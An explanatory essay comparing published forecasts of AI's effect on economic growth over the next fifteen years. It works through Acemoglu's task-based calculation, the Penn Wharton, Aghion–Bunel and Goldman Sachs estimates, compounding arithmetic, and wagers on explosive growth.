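# Forecasting AI's effect on the economy over the next fifteen years, and why past technology forecasts were unreliable

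## What a fifteen-year forecast of AI's economic effect says

Forecasts of AI's economic effect estimate how much AI will add to the output of a country or the world over a given period. Economists, banks, international organisations and AI researchers have published many of them since 2023. In the lowest, AI adds less than a tenth of a percentage point to annual growth, too little for anyone to notice. In the highest, growth reaches about 30% a year, which would make the world economy about fifty times larger within fifteen years. Several estimates in between are similar to what electricity or the computer once added. Forecasts for earlier technologies, including the Internet, were often badly wrong. A fifteen-year forecast made at the end of 2026 runs to 2041, but most published ones stop at 2030, 2035 or 2050, and they do not all measure the same thing, so comparing them takes some care.

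### Output, productivity and the baseline

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of everything an economy produces in a year. Real GDP is GDP adjusted for rising prices, and all growth rates below are real unless the text says otherwise. GDP per person, which is GDP divided by population, is the usual rough measure of how rich a country is. The economists Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, warn that measurement problems may keep some of AI's benefits out of GDP.

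Labour productivity is output per hour worked. In the United States it rose 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The research institute RAND splits labour productivity growth into three parts: better-qualified workers, more capital for each worker, and a remainder that economists call total factor productivity, or TFP. A translation agency, for example, can get more pages out of each hour by hiring more experienced translators or buying better equipment. If it gets more pages from the same people and equipment by finding a better way of working, that gain is TFP.

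Most forecasts give AI's effect as percentage points added to a baseline, which is the growth the forecaster expects without that effect. For example, a rise in growth from 2% to 3% a year is one percentage point, although the rate has gone up by half.

The baseline growth forecast may also already include some of AI's effect. The best-known American baseline comes from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which makes budget and economic projections for the US Congress and assumes that tax and spending laws stay broadly as they are. CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) projects average growth of 1.8% a year from 2027 to 2036, and it counts faster productivity growth from the spread of generative AI among the forces behind that projection. *Trump’s immigration curbs will help take 2.4 million people out of the workforce* (Bove, 2026) reports that CBO expects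 output in 2036 to be 1% higher than it would have been without AI, or roughly a tenth of a point of growth a year. Adding a separate forecast of AI's effect to the 1.8% would therefore count that tenth of a point twice.

### A higher level and a faster rate

A technology can raise output to a higher level, after which growth returns to its old pace, or it can raise the growth rate permanently. *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025), from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, projects almost entirely the first effect. AI's contribution to annual growth would peak at 0.2 percentage points in 2032, then fade as adoption levels off. GDP would be 1.5% higher in 2035 than it would be without AI, but only 0.04 percentage points of the extra annual growth would be permanent.

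In 2023, Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek worked through a case in which AI has both effects. They started from a baseline in which productivity rises by about a third over twenty years. A one-time gain of 18% from AI, spread over the first decade, increases that to just under 60%. If AI also speeds up innovation enough to add one percentage point to annual growth, productivity nearly doubles. The longer the period, the more the extra annual growth matters relative to the one-time gain.

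Steam, electricity and computers are general-purpose technologies, which spread through most industries, keep improving and prompt further inventions. *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (AI Frontiers, 2026) describes each as having a level effect, meaning that it raised output but growth then returned to trend. That fits electricity and computers better than the Industrial Revolution, because growth was close to zero before the Industrial Revolution and has not fallen back to that rate.

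Fifteen years may be too short to tell a one-time gain from a permanent increase in growth. A one-time gain of 15% spread over ten years adds about 1.4 percentage points to growth in each of those years, and during that time the data look the same as if growth had sped up permanently. The difference appears only when adoption is nearly complete, which for AI could easily be after 2041.

### Fifteen years of compounding

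Growth compounds, so output after fifteen years equals today's output multiplied by (1 + *g*)¹⁵, where *g* is the yearly growth rate.

| Growth a year | Output in 2041, as a multiple of 2026 | Years to double |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.35 | 35 |
| 2.5% | 1.45 | 28 |
| 3.5% | 1.68 | 20 |
| 4.7% | 2 | 15 |
| 10% | 4.2 | 7 |
| 30% | 51 | under 3 |

The first row is close to what the United States can expect if little changes. Double-digit growth means growth of 10% a year or more, and explosive growth means growth in world output of about 30% a year or more.

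Moll and Imas recommend that forecasters work backwards through this table, first deciding how much richer the country will be in fifteen years and then converting the answer into a yearly rate. They bet that most people would arrive at much lower growth that way. They cite no experiment, and the bet suits their case, since both think double-digit growth very unlikely in the next ten to fifteen years. Their reasoning is sound, though. Growth rates of 5% and 10% sound close, but over fifteen years the first roughly doubles output and the second quadruples it. People can more easily imagine what a country twice as rich would contain, and ask who would build and buy all of it, than judge the effect of compound growth.

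Asking what level of output a growth rate implies for 2041 makes the forecast's consequences clear, but it doesn't show that the forecast is wrong. People judge what is plausible for 2041 from living in an economy that grows by about 2% a year, and someone who expects explosive growth will reply that this experience is about to stop being a guide. The question is also useful for small growth effects, because a tenth of a point a year sounds negligible. By Bove's account, CBO's 1% of extra output in 2036 is worth several hundred billion dollars.

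Growth will not jump to a new rate overnight, and any delay further raises the rate needed later. If the US economy grows by 2% a year until 2031, it will need to grow by 6.1% a year over the next decade to be twice its current size by 2041. To be ten times its current size, it would need to grow by almost 25% a year over that decade, compared with 16.6% a year if the faster growth had begun at once.

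One quarter's growth is a poor guide to AI's effect on the economy over fifteen years. US real GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). The bureau's first estimate for that quarter was 3.4%. The rate in the second quarter was 2.2%. An annual rate is how much GDP would grow in a year if the quarter's pace lasted, and the actual rise over the three months of the third quarter was about 1.1%.

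### Three guesses in one number

Every estimate of AI's effect on growth depends on three separate guesses: what AI systems will be able to do, how quickly firms and people will use them, and how that use will affect output. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, accurate forecasters and the public. It similarly describes such forecasts as unavoidably joint forecasts of capability and of diffusion, the spread of a technology into actual use.

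A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how the guesses combine. Suppose AI becomes able to do work that makes up 30% of the economy's output, firms use it for half of that work by 2041, and it cuts the cost of the work by 20%. The gain is 0.30 × 0.50 × 0.20, or 3% more output, which is about 0.2 points of growth a year. Doubling each guess raises the gain to 24%, or about 1.4 points a year. Neither set of guesses is absurd, but the first result is near the bottom of the published range and the second is near the most optimistic of the conventional forecasts. An error in one guess multiplies the errors in the other two. The models that reach double-digit annual growth include something this calculation leaves out, such as machines that replace human labour almost everywhere.

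A forecast can also get one of these guesses right and the next one wrong. AI Frontiers gives the example of medical imaging, where AI reads scans more accurately than most radiologists, but a hospital that wants to use it has to deal with device regulation, malpractice liability and insurance codes. Someone could have predicted the capability perfectly and still been wrong by years about the economic effect.

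Karger and colleagues asked for two sorts of forecast to separate disagreement about AI progress from disagreement about its economic effects. An unconditional forecast averages over everything the forecaster thinks possible. A conditional forecast assumes a particular scenario, in this case a rapid one in which AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. The median unconditional forecast in every group was growth of 2.5% a year. Economists' median forecast rose to 3.5% under the rapid scenario, but their forecasts also varied more. The researchers concluded that most of the disagreement concerns what very capable AI would do to the economy. They contrast this with a view they attribute to the economist Tom Cunningham, that people disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve. Their result describes the people they surveyed. Cunningham's explanation holds up better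 for published models, which also differ enormously in how much work they assume AI will take over.

### The published range

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, November 2025) collects fourteen published forecasts, the earliest from March 2023. The seven below span the range and come from Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT; the Penn Wharton Budget Model; the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries; the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel; the bank Goldman Sachs; the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh; and Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI.

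| Forecast | Figure, % a year | What it measures | Place and period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07 | Addition to TFP growth | US, ten years |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model | 0.15 | Addition to productivity and GDP growth | US, to 2035 |
| OECD | 0.25–0.6 | Addition to TFP growth | US, ten years |
| Aghion and Bunel | 0.68–1.3 | Addition to productivity growth (lowest figure: TFP) | Ten years |
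| Goldman Sachs | 1.5 | Addition to labour productivity growth | US, ten years after widespread adoption |
| Korinek and Suh | 18 | Total output growth | Scenario with full automation within 20 years |
| Epoch AI | 30 | Total growth of world output | Model's default settings, by 2035 |

Cunningham lists all of these as annual excess growth, but the last two are total growth rates for the economy, including the baseline. In Korinek and Suh's scenario, growth rises about tenfold, to 18%, so the addition is nearer 16 points. The rows for TFP understate the effect on output per hour, because higher TFP makes new equipment more profitable, so firms buy more of it. The OECD's 0.25 to 0.6 points of TFP correspond to 0.4 to 0.9 points of labour productivity.

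Confusing annual rates with ten-year totals leads to large mistakes. AI Frontiers reports a 25-fold gap between Acemoglu's and Korinek's forecasts, but it gets that number by dividing Korinek's 18% a year by Acemoglu's 0.71%, which is a ten-year total. The gap between their annual rates is about 250-fold.

Twelve of the fourteen forecasts are below three points, and the other two are at 18 and 30. The twelve are less independent than they look. Forecasts for Europe by economists at the European Central Bank and the International Monetary Fund reuse Acemoglu's method. The Bank for International Settlements assumed a productivity gain of 1.5 points a year, based partly on Goldman Sachs's work, and calculated the consequences. The similarity of the twelve forecasts is therefore weaker evidence than similar results from twelve separate investigations would be. The highest forecast is the output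 of Epoch AI's model, whose lead author, Ege Erdil, has said that he does not personally expect average US growth of 30% over the next ten years.

### When a forecast can be scored

People can check a forecast later only if it gives a quantity that somebody will measure, a date, and a probability. Most statements about AI and growth lack at least one of these. Moll and Imas quote the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote that the coming decade "could see economic growth rates of 30%/year and beyond". This gives a quantity and a rough date, but "could" fits any outcome. Goldman Sachs gives a quantity and a ten-year period, but the period begins with widespread adoption, which is hard to date. Moll and Imas call growth above 10% "extremely unlikely" without giving a probability, and they say outright that they are not making a forecast.

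Forecasts of AI's contribution to growth are also hard to check, because no statistical office measures it. Checking Acemoglu's 0.71% or CBO's 1% would require knowing how the same economy would have done without AI. Total growth is measurable, but it varies for many other reasons. CBO gives a two-thirds chance that US growth in 2026 alone will be between 0.5% and 3.9%. An AI effect of a few tenths of a point can't be picked out within a range that wide. Forecasts of very fast growth are much easier to test, because an effect of ten points would be obvious.

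Moll has bet money on one such test. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms that he and Andrew Ho agreed in August 2026 with the philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen. MacAskill's side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, US real GDP per person is at least 15% above its previous peak, counting only peaks at least a year old. Growth is measured from the peak so that a rebound from a recession does not count as fast growth. The terms specify the government data series and count only humans in the population, even if official statistics one day include AI systems. MacAskill's side stakes $60,000 against $240,000, so it breaks even if the chance of fast growth is 20%. The bet therefore implies that MacAskill's side puts the chance above 20% and Moll's side puts it below.

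*Explosive Growth Bet* gives the terms of an earlier bet between Matthew Barnett, who worked on Epoch AI's model, and Ted Sanders. The bet runs until January 2043, about a year past the fifteen-year mark. Barnett wins if, by then, either world output or world energy consumption in a single year exceeds its previous yearly peak by 30%.

A single outcome is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. Someone who gives fast growth a 20% chance has not made a mistake if it happens, because things with a 20% chance happen one time in five. The fair test is calibration, the match between stated confidence and results over many forecasts. About nine in ten of the events a person gives a 90% chance should happen. But a forecaster can be well calibrated by quoting the long-run average every time, so scoring rules also reward confidence in the right direction. The most common, the Brier score, squares the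 difference between the probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If fast growth does not arrive by 2033, a forecast of 20% scores 0.04 and a forecast of 2% scores 0.0004, a small difference. If it does arrive, they score 0.64 and 0.96.

Fifteen-year forecasts of AI's economic effect made in 2026 can't be scored until 2041, and will then provide only a handful of scores. Until then, any forecaster's record has to come from shorter-term questions or from fifteen-year forecasts about older technologies, whose outcomes are already known.

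## The view that AI will add little

The lowest published forecast comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu. His paper *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2024) estimates that AI will raise total factor productivity in the United States by no more than 0.66% in total over ten years, or about 0.064 percentage points a year. The April 2024 draft estimated 0.71%. Marginal Revolution's blog post about the draft, *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), gives that figure, and Cunningham and AI Frontiers still use it.

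Acemoglu takes the gains measured in early experiments at close to face value. His forecast is low because he thinks firms will find it profitable to use AI for only about a twentieth of the economy's work within ten years, and even a large saving on that share is small for the economy as a whole.

### Hulten's theorem

Acemoglu treats the economy as a list of tasks, each done by people or machines, and asks which ones AI makes cheaper. To estimate the effect on the whole economy, he uses a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. Under Hulten's theorem, an improvement in one activity raises the economy's productivity by that activity's share of GDP times the cost saving there. If payroll work makes up 1% of the economy and new software cuts its cost by a fifth, the economy's productivity rises by 0.2%.

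The saving also has indirect effects. Firms may buy more payroll work now that it is cheaper, and some payroll clerks will move to other jobs. But in a competitive economy, labour and capital are already used roughly where they are worth most, so moving a little of either to another task gains almost nothing. For a small improvement, only the direct saving matters. The theorem therefore assumes competitive markets and small changes. It also assumes constant returns to scale, which means that doubling all the inputs doubles the output. It holds whether AI replaces workers or makes them faster, so Acemoglu does not have to separate the two.

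This formula can't give a large gain for a technology that affects only a small share of the economy. If AI did 5% of the economy's work for free, the one-time gain would be only about 5%, or half a percentage point a year if spread over a decade.

### The calculation

Acemoglu takes nearly all of his inputs from other people's studies. For the share of work that AI could do, he uses a study by Eloundou and colleagues, who asked OpenAI's GPT-4 to rate 19,265 tasks from a catalogue of American occupations. The ratings cover what language models could do with software that people might later build on them. Acemoglu counts a task as exposed if AI could do more than half of it, weights each occupation by its total wages, and finds that 20% of US work is exposed. He assumes that the same share of GDP is exposed.

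Firms won't automate every task they can, because automating some tasks would cost more than it's worth. Svanberg and colleagues, who studied computer vision, estimated that firms could profitably automate 23% of the exposed tasks within ten years. Applying that share to the 20% of the economy's tasks that are exposed to AI gives 4.6% of all tasks.

The cost saving comes from two experiments. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave office workers short writing jobs, such as press releases, and found that those with ChatGPT finished 40% faster. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied a company that gave an AI assistant to some of its customer service staff, who then resolved queries 14% faster. The average is 27%, which Acemoglu reads as a saving in labour costs. Labour makes up 53.5% of costs in the industries where the exposed work takes place, so the saving on total cost is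 14.4%. The whole calculation fits on one line:

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066, or 0.66%

Including the extra investment that higher TFP brings, Acemoglu estimates that AI will raise GDP by 1.16% over the decade if the capital stock keeps pace with output, and by at most 1.56% if AI sets off an investment boom like those around earlier automation. He adds that the extra GDP from a boom does not make consumers better off, because they give up consumption to fund the investment.

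Acemoglu also considers a third experiment, by Sida Peng and colleagues, in which programmers with an AI coding assistant finished a set task 55.8% faster. Including it raises the ten-year gain to 0.89%, but he leaves it out of his main estimate because the task was narrow and the assistant's training had covered it thoroughly.

The same formula can test larger forecasts. Goldman Sachs's forecast of 1.5 points a year corresponds to roughly 9% more TFP over ten years. If AI saves 14.4% of the cost of each task, firms would have to use it profitably for about 60% of the work in the economy to produce that gain. This requirement is the best argument for the low view, because anyone who forecasts a large gain within a decade has to name the tasks, claim much larger savings, or point to something outside the formula.

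### Tasks that are hard to learn

Acemoglu thinks even 0.66% is probably too high, because the experiments tested AI on tasks that are easy for it to learn. He calls a task easy if success can be measured reliably and depends in a simple way on what one does, as with boiling an egg or writing a standard piece of code, which either runs or crashes. Finding the cause of a persistent cough is harder, because many past events may have contributed and there is no large, carefully checked record of which diagnoses and treatments turned out right. An AI system then has to learn from what doctors usually do, so it will tend to perform like an average doctor.

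To estimate how much this matters, Acemoglu and a research assistant sorted the 4,089 exposed tasks into easy and hard, classing verbs such as "compute" and "transcribe" as easy and verbs such as "diagnose" and "hire" as hard. They labelled 500 tasks by hand and trained a program to label the rest. About 73% of the exposed work was easy. For the hard remainder, Acemoglu assumes a labour-cost saving of 7%, half of what the customer service study found. He acknowledges that he has no data for this number. The resulting TFP gain is 0.53% over ten years, which he considers the more reasonable estimate.

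AI Frontiers presents this sharp divide between easy and hard tasks as the heart of Acemoglu's disagreement with Anton Korinek, who sees task difficulty as a continuum that AI systems will gradually climb. Korinek may well be right, but the divide has little effect on Acemoglu's forecast. Removing it only raises the forecast from 0.53% back to 0.66%, which is still low, mainly because of the 4.6% figure.

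AI systems' success on medical licensing and bar exams, which AI Frontiers cites as evidence for the opposing view, is consistent with Acemoglu's argument. An exam has an answer key, so it is close to what he means by an easy task. His argument allows for AI outperforming experts wherever somebody can check the result, as in his example of protein folding. He expects weak results in work where nobody ever finds out who was right, and exam scores can't test that prediction.

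### Penn Wharton's projection

The Penn Wharton Budget Model uses Acemoglu's formula with different inputs and adds a timetable based on how workers took up personal computers, the Internet, smartphones and cloud computing. Within about ten years of each technology's first mass-market product, 40 to 50% of workers were using it at work, and adoption then slowed sharply. Its researchers assume that generative AI will follow a similar path from the launch of ChatGPT in 2022, although early use has spread somewhat faster than that of the older technologies. On this timetable, AI's contribution to growth rises from 0.01 percentage points in 2025 to 0.09 in 2027, 0.18 in 2030 and a peak of 0.2 in 2032.

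| Input or result | Acemoglu | Penn Wharton Budget Model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy exposed to AI | 20% | 40% |
| Share of exposed tasks worth automating | 23% | 23% |
| Share of GDP affected | 4.6% | Just under 10%, rising to about 15% over two decades |
| Saving in labour costs | 27% | 25%, rising to 40% over the coming decades |
| Gain in TFP | 0.66% over ten years | 1.5% by 2035, nearly 3% by 2055, 3.7% by 2075 |

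Most of the gap in exposure comes from how the two teams read the same data. Eloundou and colleagues sorted tasks into five groups, according to whether AI could do none of the task, up to half, 50 to 90%, 90 to 99%, or all of it. They scored the groups 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Acemoglu took a score of 0.5 to mean that AI could do half of the task, so he left out the whole 50 to 90% group. According to the Penn Wharton Budget Model, the tasks he calls exposed are only those where AI could do at least 90% of the work.

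This looks like a misreading of the scale. Using 40% instead of 20%, with everything else unchanged, doubles the ten-year result of Acemoglu's formula from 0.66% to 1.3%. He describes 0.66% as an upper bound, but it is one only if all his inputs are right.

Other forecasters expect small gains for different reasons. The Congressional Budget Office expects AI to add 1% to output in 2036, close to Acemoglu's figure for GDP. The economist Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution*, thinks the US would be lucky if AI matched even the productivity growth of the late 1990s and early 2000s, when output per hour grew by about 3% a year. That short burst was the only one since US productivity growth slowed sharply in the 1970s. Frey doubts AI will match it because AI creates a bottleneck that earlier digital tools largely avoided.

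### Where the inputs came from and how old they are

The 27% saving comes from studies of AI systems that are now several generations old. Noy and Zhang's participants used ChatGPT with GPT-3.5, the model it launched with, and the customer service study also dates from 2023. Applying their results to the whole decade up to 2034 means assuming that better models will not save more on each task. The Penn Wharton Budget Model lets the saving rise to 40%, but only over several decades, and most of the seven studies behind its starting value also date from 2023.

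Newer evidence suggests that AI saves more time. Adhikari (2026) compares Acemoglu's estimate with one based on the Economic Index, Anthropic's published data on how people use its AI models. In both estimates, AI affects work that accounts for about 18 to 20% of wages. But the experiments behind Acemoglu's estimate found that people work 1.2 to 1.6 times as fast with AI, while the usage data imply 9 to 12 times. Adhikari attributes a roughly sixteenfold gap in the results to this difference alone. Acemoglu's estimate is that AI adds 0.06 percentage points a year to productivity growth, and the one based on usage data is 0.7 to 1.2 points.

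The usage data may overstate the savings from AI. People bring a chatbot the tasks it handles well, which are not a fair sample of all exposed tasks, and some of the time saved can go to checking the answers. The speed-up also can't explain the whole gap if savings are measured as a share of the original cost, as in Acemoglu's formula. A person who works ten times as fast saves 90% of the labour, a little over three times Acemoglu's 27%. That raises his result to 2.2% over ten years, so the rest of the sixteenfold gap must come from other choices in the calculation. Using the 40% exposure share as well gives 4.4%, or a little over 0.4 points a year, which is a middling forecast similar to the OECD's. The theorem is only approximate for savings this large.

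The 23% now looks like the weakest of the inputs. It comes from a study of computer vision, the technology for recognising what is in an image. Acemoglu applies it to every kind of AI because he had no other source, and admits that this is "not an innocuous step". It is probably too low for AI in general. A firm that wants a vision system to inspect its own products usually has to pay for one built for them, but the cost of a general chatbot is spread over millions of customers. The Penn Wharton Budget Model and, according to Cunningham, the International Monetary Fund's forecast for Europe use the same 23%, so one estimate about image recognition lowers at least three forecasts.

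The formula can give larger estimates. An application to the euro area, which Cunningham also lists, gives 2.9% over ten years. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel choose higher values for every input and get 6.8% from the formula for the same period. Acemoglu's own centre, the MIT Stone Center, published a side-by-side comparison in *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, along with a calculator that lets readers enter their own values.

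### What the formula leaves out

Some factors missing from the forecast would make it larger. Acemoglu tests one of them, falling computing costs. He uses a scenario from Svanberg and colleagues in which the cost of computer vision falls by 10% a year and firms can profitably automate 30% of exposed tasks instead of 23%. This raises the ten-year gain to about 0.9%. He considers this decline too fast, because chips are only part of the cost of a working system, which also needs programming and data.

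New products and new kinds of work are a more serious omission. Acemoglu agrees that they were important for electricity and the Internet, but he leaves them out because they are hard to measure, because the industry is putting its effort into automation and advertising instead, and because useful new tasks may need new policies and institutions before they appear. Difficulty of measurement doesn't justify counting them as zero. His point about the industry's priorities is better, though it describes 2024 and could soon be out of date.

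His own research suggests the omission is large. In *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite* (Conversations with Tyler, 2026), he said that 40 to 50% of the work Americans now do is related to tasks that emerged after the Second World War. New tasks arrive slowly, so they may add little over ten years, but they matter more over fifteen.

Acemoglu makes one rough attempt to include new tasks, but only harmful ones, such as manipulative advertising, addictive social media and cyberattacks. He takes the revenue from such activities to be about 2% of US GDP. A study by Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found that students would pay to keep using TikTok or Instagram while others did, but would also pay to have everyone, themselves included, stop. Using the sums those students named, Acemoglu calculates that AI could add 2% to GDP while making people worse off by the equivalent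 of 0.72% of their consumption. The calculation illustrates why he doesn't treat every increase in GDP as a benefit, but he calls it very speculative, and it rests on two apps and one group of young users.

The formula also omits AI's effect on research. If AI helps scientists and engineers make discoveries faster, productivity keeps growing after firms have automated everything worth automating. Acemoglu left this out because he thought large advances of that kind were unlikely within ten years. The Penn Wharton Budget Model also leaves it out, and notes that AI could help or harm innovation. People who expect fast growth find this omission the hardest to accept.

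Acemoglu also leaves out factors that would make his forecast smaller. He ignores the cost of reorganising a firm around a new technology, although he cites research suggesting that digital technologies can take twenty years or more to pay off. He also ignores how little firms had invested in AI. Fewer than 1.5% of US businesses had put any money into it in 2019, though that figure is far out of date. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, report that adoption is growing rapidly among firms and consumers. But they also find that most firms use AI lightly or not at all, and that its effect on aggregate productivity appears small so far.

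### What Acemoglu says in 2026

Acemoglu has changed his forecast very little. In June 2026 he told Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*, that he expected AI to profitably automate about 5% of tasks over the next decade, raising TFP by about 0.55% and GDP by 1 to 1.5%. He said that very large gains from automation would need something close to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do essentially all the tasks a person can, and he doubts that this is near. His small forecast therefore depends on such systems not arriving soon, though he seldom presents it as conditional.

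The biggest change since Acemoglu's paper is the spread of AI agents, which carry out a goal over many steps without a person directing each one. Companies sell them as replacements for employees. Acemoglu calls that "a losing proposition" in CuencaHighLife's *Nobel prize winning economist remains skeptical that AI will replace human workers*, and regards agents as tools for particular pieces of a job. In an example reported by Digital Today, an X-ray technician handles 30 different tasks, and a hospital that automates several of them still needs the technician. This is a good argument against whole occupations disappearing soon, but a weaker defence of the forecast, because Hulten's theorem counts savings on tasks whether or not any job disappears.

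In July 2026 the economist Tyler Cowen asked Acemoglu on Conversations with Tyler whether he would revise his estimates. Acemoglu said he would, "a little bit, but not radically". He said models had advanced faster than he expected in 2024, but the applications that ordinary firms need had developed "pretty sluggishly". Cowen suggested that AI should add at least half a point to productivity growth, as information technology did in the late 1990s. Acemoglu said he wished it would, but that the 1990s boom followed about twenty years of investment and growth over the whole period was not especially fast. He expects the same pattern for 2024 to 2034, with one or two years of very rapid growth in an otherwise ordinary decade.

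That answer makes Acemoglu's forecast harder to prove wrong before 2034, because a strong year or two would fit his view as well as his critics'. His forecast is also well below those of many economists who reject the most dramatic predictions. Moll and Imas, for example, consider growth of 4 to 5% a year a reasonable baseline for the next ten to fifteen years. That is two or three percentage points a year more than CBO projects, whereas Acemoglu's GDP figures imply an extra tenth of a point. Fortune (2026) reports that Brynjolfsson, whose customer service study supplied the 14% in Acemoglu's calculation, also expects much larger gains.

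In a social media exchange that Gans collected in October (*The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*, 2026), Acemoglu grants that current models have "impressive capabilities" and calls AI "potentially very important and transformative". But he objects to the direction the industry has chosen, and has argued since the 2024 paper that tools giving electricians, nurses and teachers reliable information would produce much bigger gains than general chatbots.

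He has also said he would change his mind if small and medium-sized firms could buy AI applications off the shelf, which might be possible within two or three years if agents make it easy to write software. He told Cowen that this "would be a game-changer", though he still expects it to happen slowly.

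## The view that AI will matter about as much as electricity or computers

Many economists treat AI as a general-purpose technology as important as electricity or the computer. They expect far more from it than Acemoglu does, but nothing close to double-digit growth. Most of their forecasts are for AI to add between 0.25 and 1.5 percentage points to annual productivity growth for about a decade, though the gains may take years to begin. US labour productivity grew by about 1.4% a year over the past decade, according to Fortune (2026), so one extra point would raise that rate by about 70%.

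*Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) contrasts the light bulb, whose boost to growth faded once everyone had one, with the dynamo and the microscope, whose effects lasted longer. Most forecasts in the middle of the published range include only the gain from spreading AI through existing work, not any effect on research.

### Comparing AI with two earlier waves

One way to estimate the gain from AI is to look at how earlier technologies affected growth. *AI and Growth* (Aghion and Bunel, 2024) compares labour productivity growth before, during and after two waves of adoption, leaving out 1914 to 1920 because of the First World War.

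| Wave | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity, Europe | 1.8% a year (1899–1913) | 3.1% (1921–1932) | 1.4% (1933–1938) |
| Digital technology, US | 1.4% a year (1984–1995) | 2.2% (1996–2007) | 1.0% (2008–2017) |

Growth rose by 1.3 percentage points during the electricity wave and by 0.8 points during the digital wave. Aghion and Bunel conclude that AI should add between 0.8 and 1.3 points a year over the following decade. They expect this gain to stop once the whole economy has adopted AI.

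The subtraction counts the effects of everything else that changed at the same time as part of each technology's gain. Much of Europe was still rebuilding in the 1920s, for example, and dropping the years before 1921 only partly corrects for that. The baseline is also debatable, and two waves are too few to settle the matter. Growth was slower after each wave than before it, and if the later rate better indicates what would have happened without the technology, the gains become 1.7 and 1.2 points.

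In his 2025 talk *AI and Economic Growth*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones points out that US income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. Electricity, antibiotics, computers and the Internet all arrived in that time without moving growth far from that rate. Jones suggests that new ideas keep getting harder to find, so the economy may need a steady supply of great inventions just to keep growing at 2%. If so, AI could make growth a full percentage point higher than it would otherwise be, and growth would still not accelerate. Jones calls this the worst case and leans towards the view that AI will change the economy profoundly within 25 years.

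### Acemoglu's formula with higher inputs

Aghion and Bunel then put their own numbers into Acemoglu's formula:

0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 = 0.068, or 6.8% over ten years

That is about 0.68 percentage points of TFP growth a year, roughly ten times Acemoglu's result. The last column of the table below shows Acemoglu's ten-year gain of 0.66% recalculated with only that input changed. Both sets of inputs are as the MIT Stone Center lists them.

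| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio | Acemoglu's gain with this change alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy exposed to AI | 20% | 60% | 3.0 | 2.0% |
| Share of exposed tasks worth automating | 23% | 50% | 2.2 | 1.4% |
| Saving in labour costs | 27% | 40% | 1.5 | 1.0% |
| Labour's share of costs | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 | 0.7% |

Exposure makes the biggest difference, and Aghion and Bunel have the weakest evidence for it. Their 60% comes from a study by Pizzinelli and colleagues, who looked at the abilities that occupations require instead of the tasks they involve. Studies of tasks give 18.5% to 20%. An occupation can require abilities that AI has, such as written comprehension, even though AI can't do much of the work. The study also doesn't measure shares of GDP, so Aghion and Bunel assume the GDP share is similar. With the Penn Wharton Budget Model's 40% in place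 of 60%, their formula gives 4.6% over ten years, or a little under half a point a year.

Aghion and Bunel make a better case on the second input. Keeping Acemoglu's 23% fixed for ten years assumes that AI gets no cheaper. They use an estimate that computing costs fall by 22% a year, which raises the share to about 50% within a decade. If costs halved every year, the share would reach about 80%. Acemoglu objects that computing is only part of the cost of a working system, but assuming no decline at all is harder to defend.

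To estimate the saving on each task, they average three experiments, including the programming study that Acemoglu left out. They also use a higher figure for the customer service study, because they read its gain as 14% in the first month and about 25% after three months, once staff had got used to the tool. Their lowest plausible values for all the inputs give 0.07 points a year, and their highest give 1.24.

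The two methods agree more closely once their headline figures are converted to the same measure. The comparison with past waves gives labour productivity growth, while the formula gives TFP growth. Cunningham's notes on the paper list a long-run multiplier of about 1.5 for converting TFP into labour productivity. Applying it to 0.68 points of TFP growth gives about one point of labour productivity growth, which is within the range of 0.8 to 1.3 from the past waves. This gives the estimate some support, although both methods allow very different inputs.

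Aghion and Bunel say their figure is too low because it leaves out AI's ability to help produce new ideas, which would raise growth permanently. They don't estimate this effect, partly because laboratories still have to test what AI proposes, for example to find out which of millions of possible new materials are useful. They say the figure may also be too high because it leaves out weak competition. They argue that the big digital firms first raised American productivity growth and then came to control whole sectors, which discouraged new firms from entering. Those same firms already dominate the data and computing power that AI needs, so they could hold back newcomers from the start.

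### Goldman Sachs and the OECD

Goldman Sachs published the best-known forecast of this kind in March 2023. Its economists Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani estimated that generative AI could add just under 1.5 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth over ten years. They compared this to the boosts that followed the electric motor and the personal computer.

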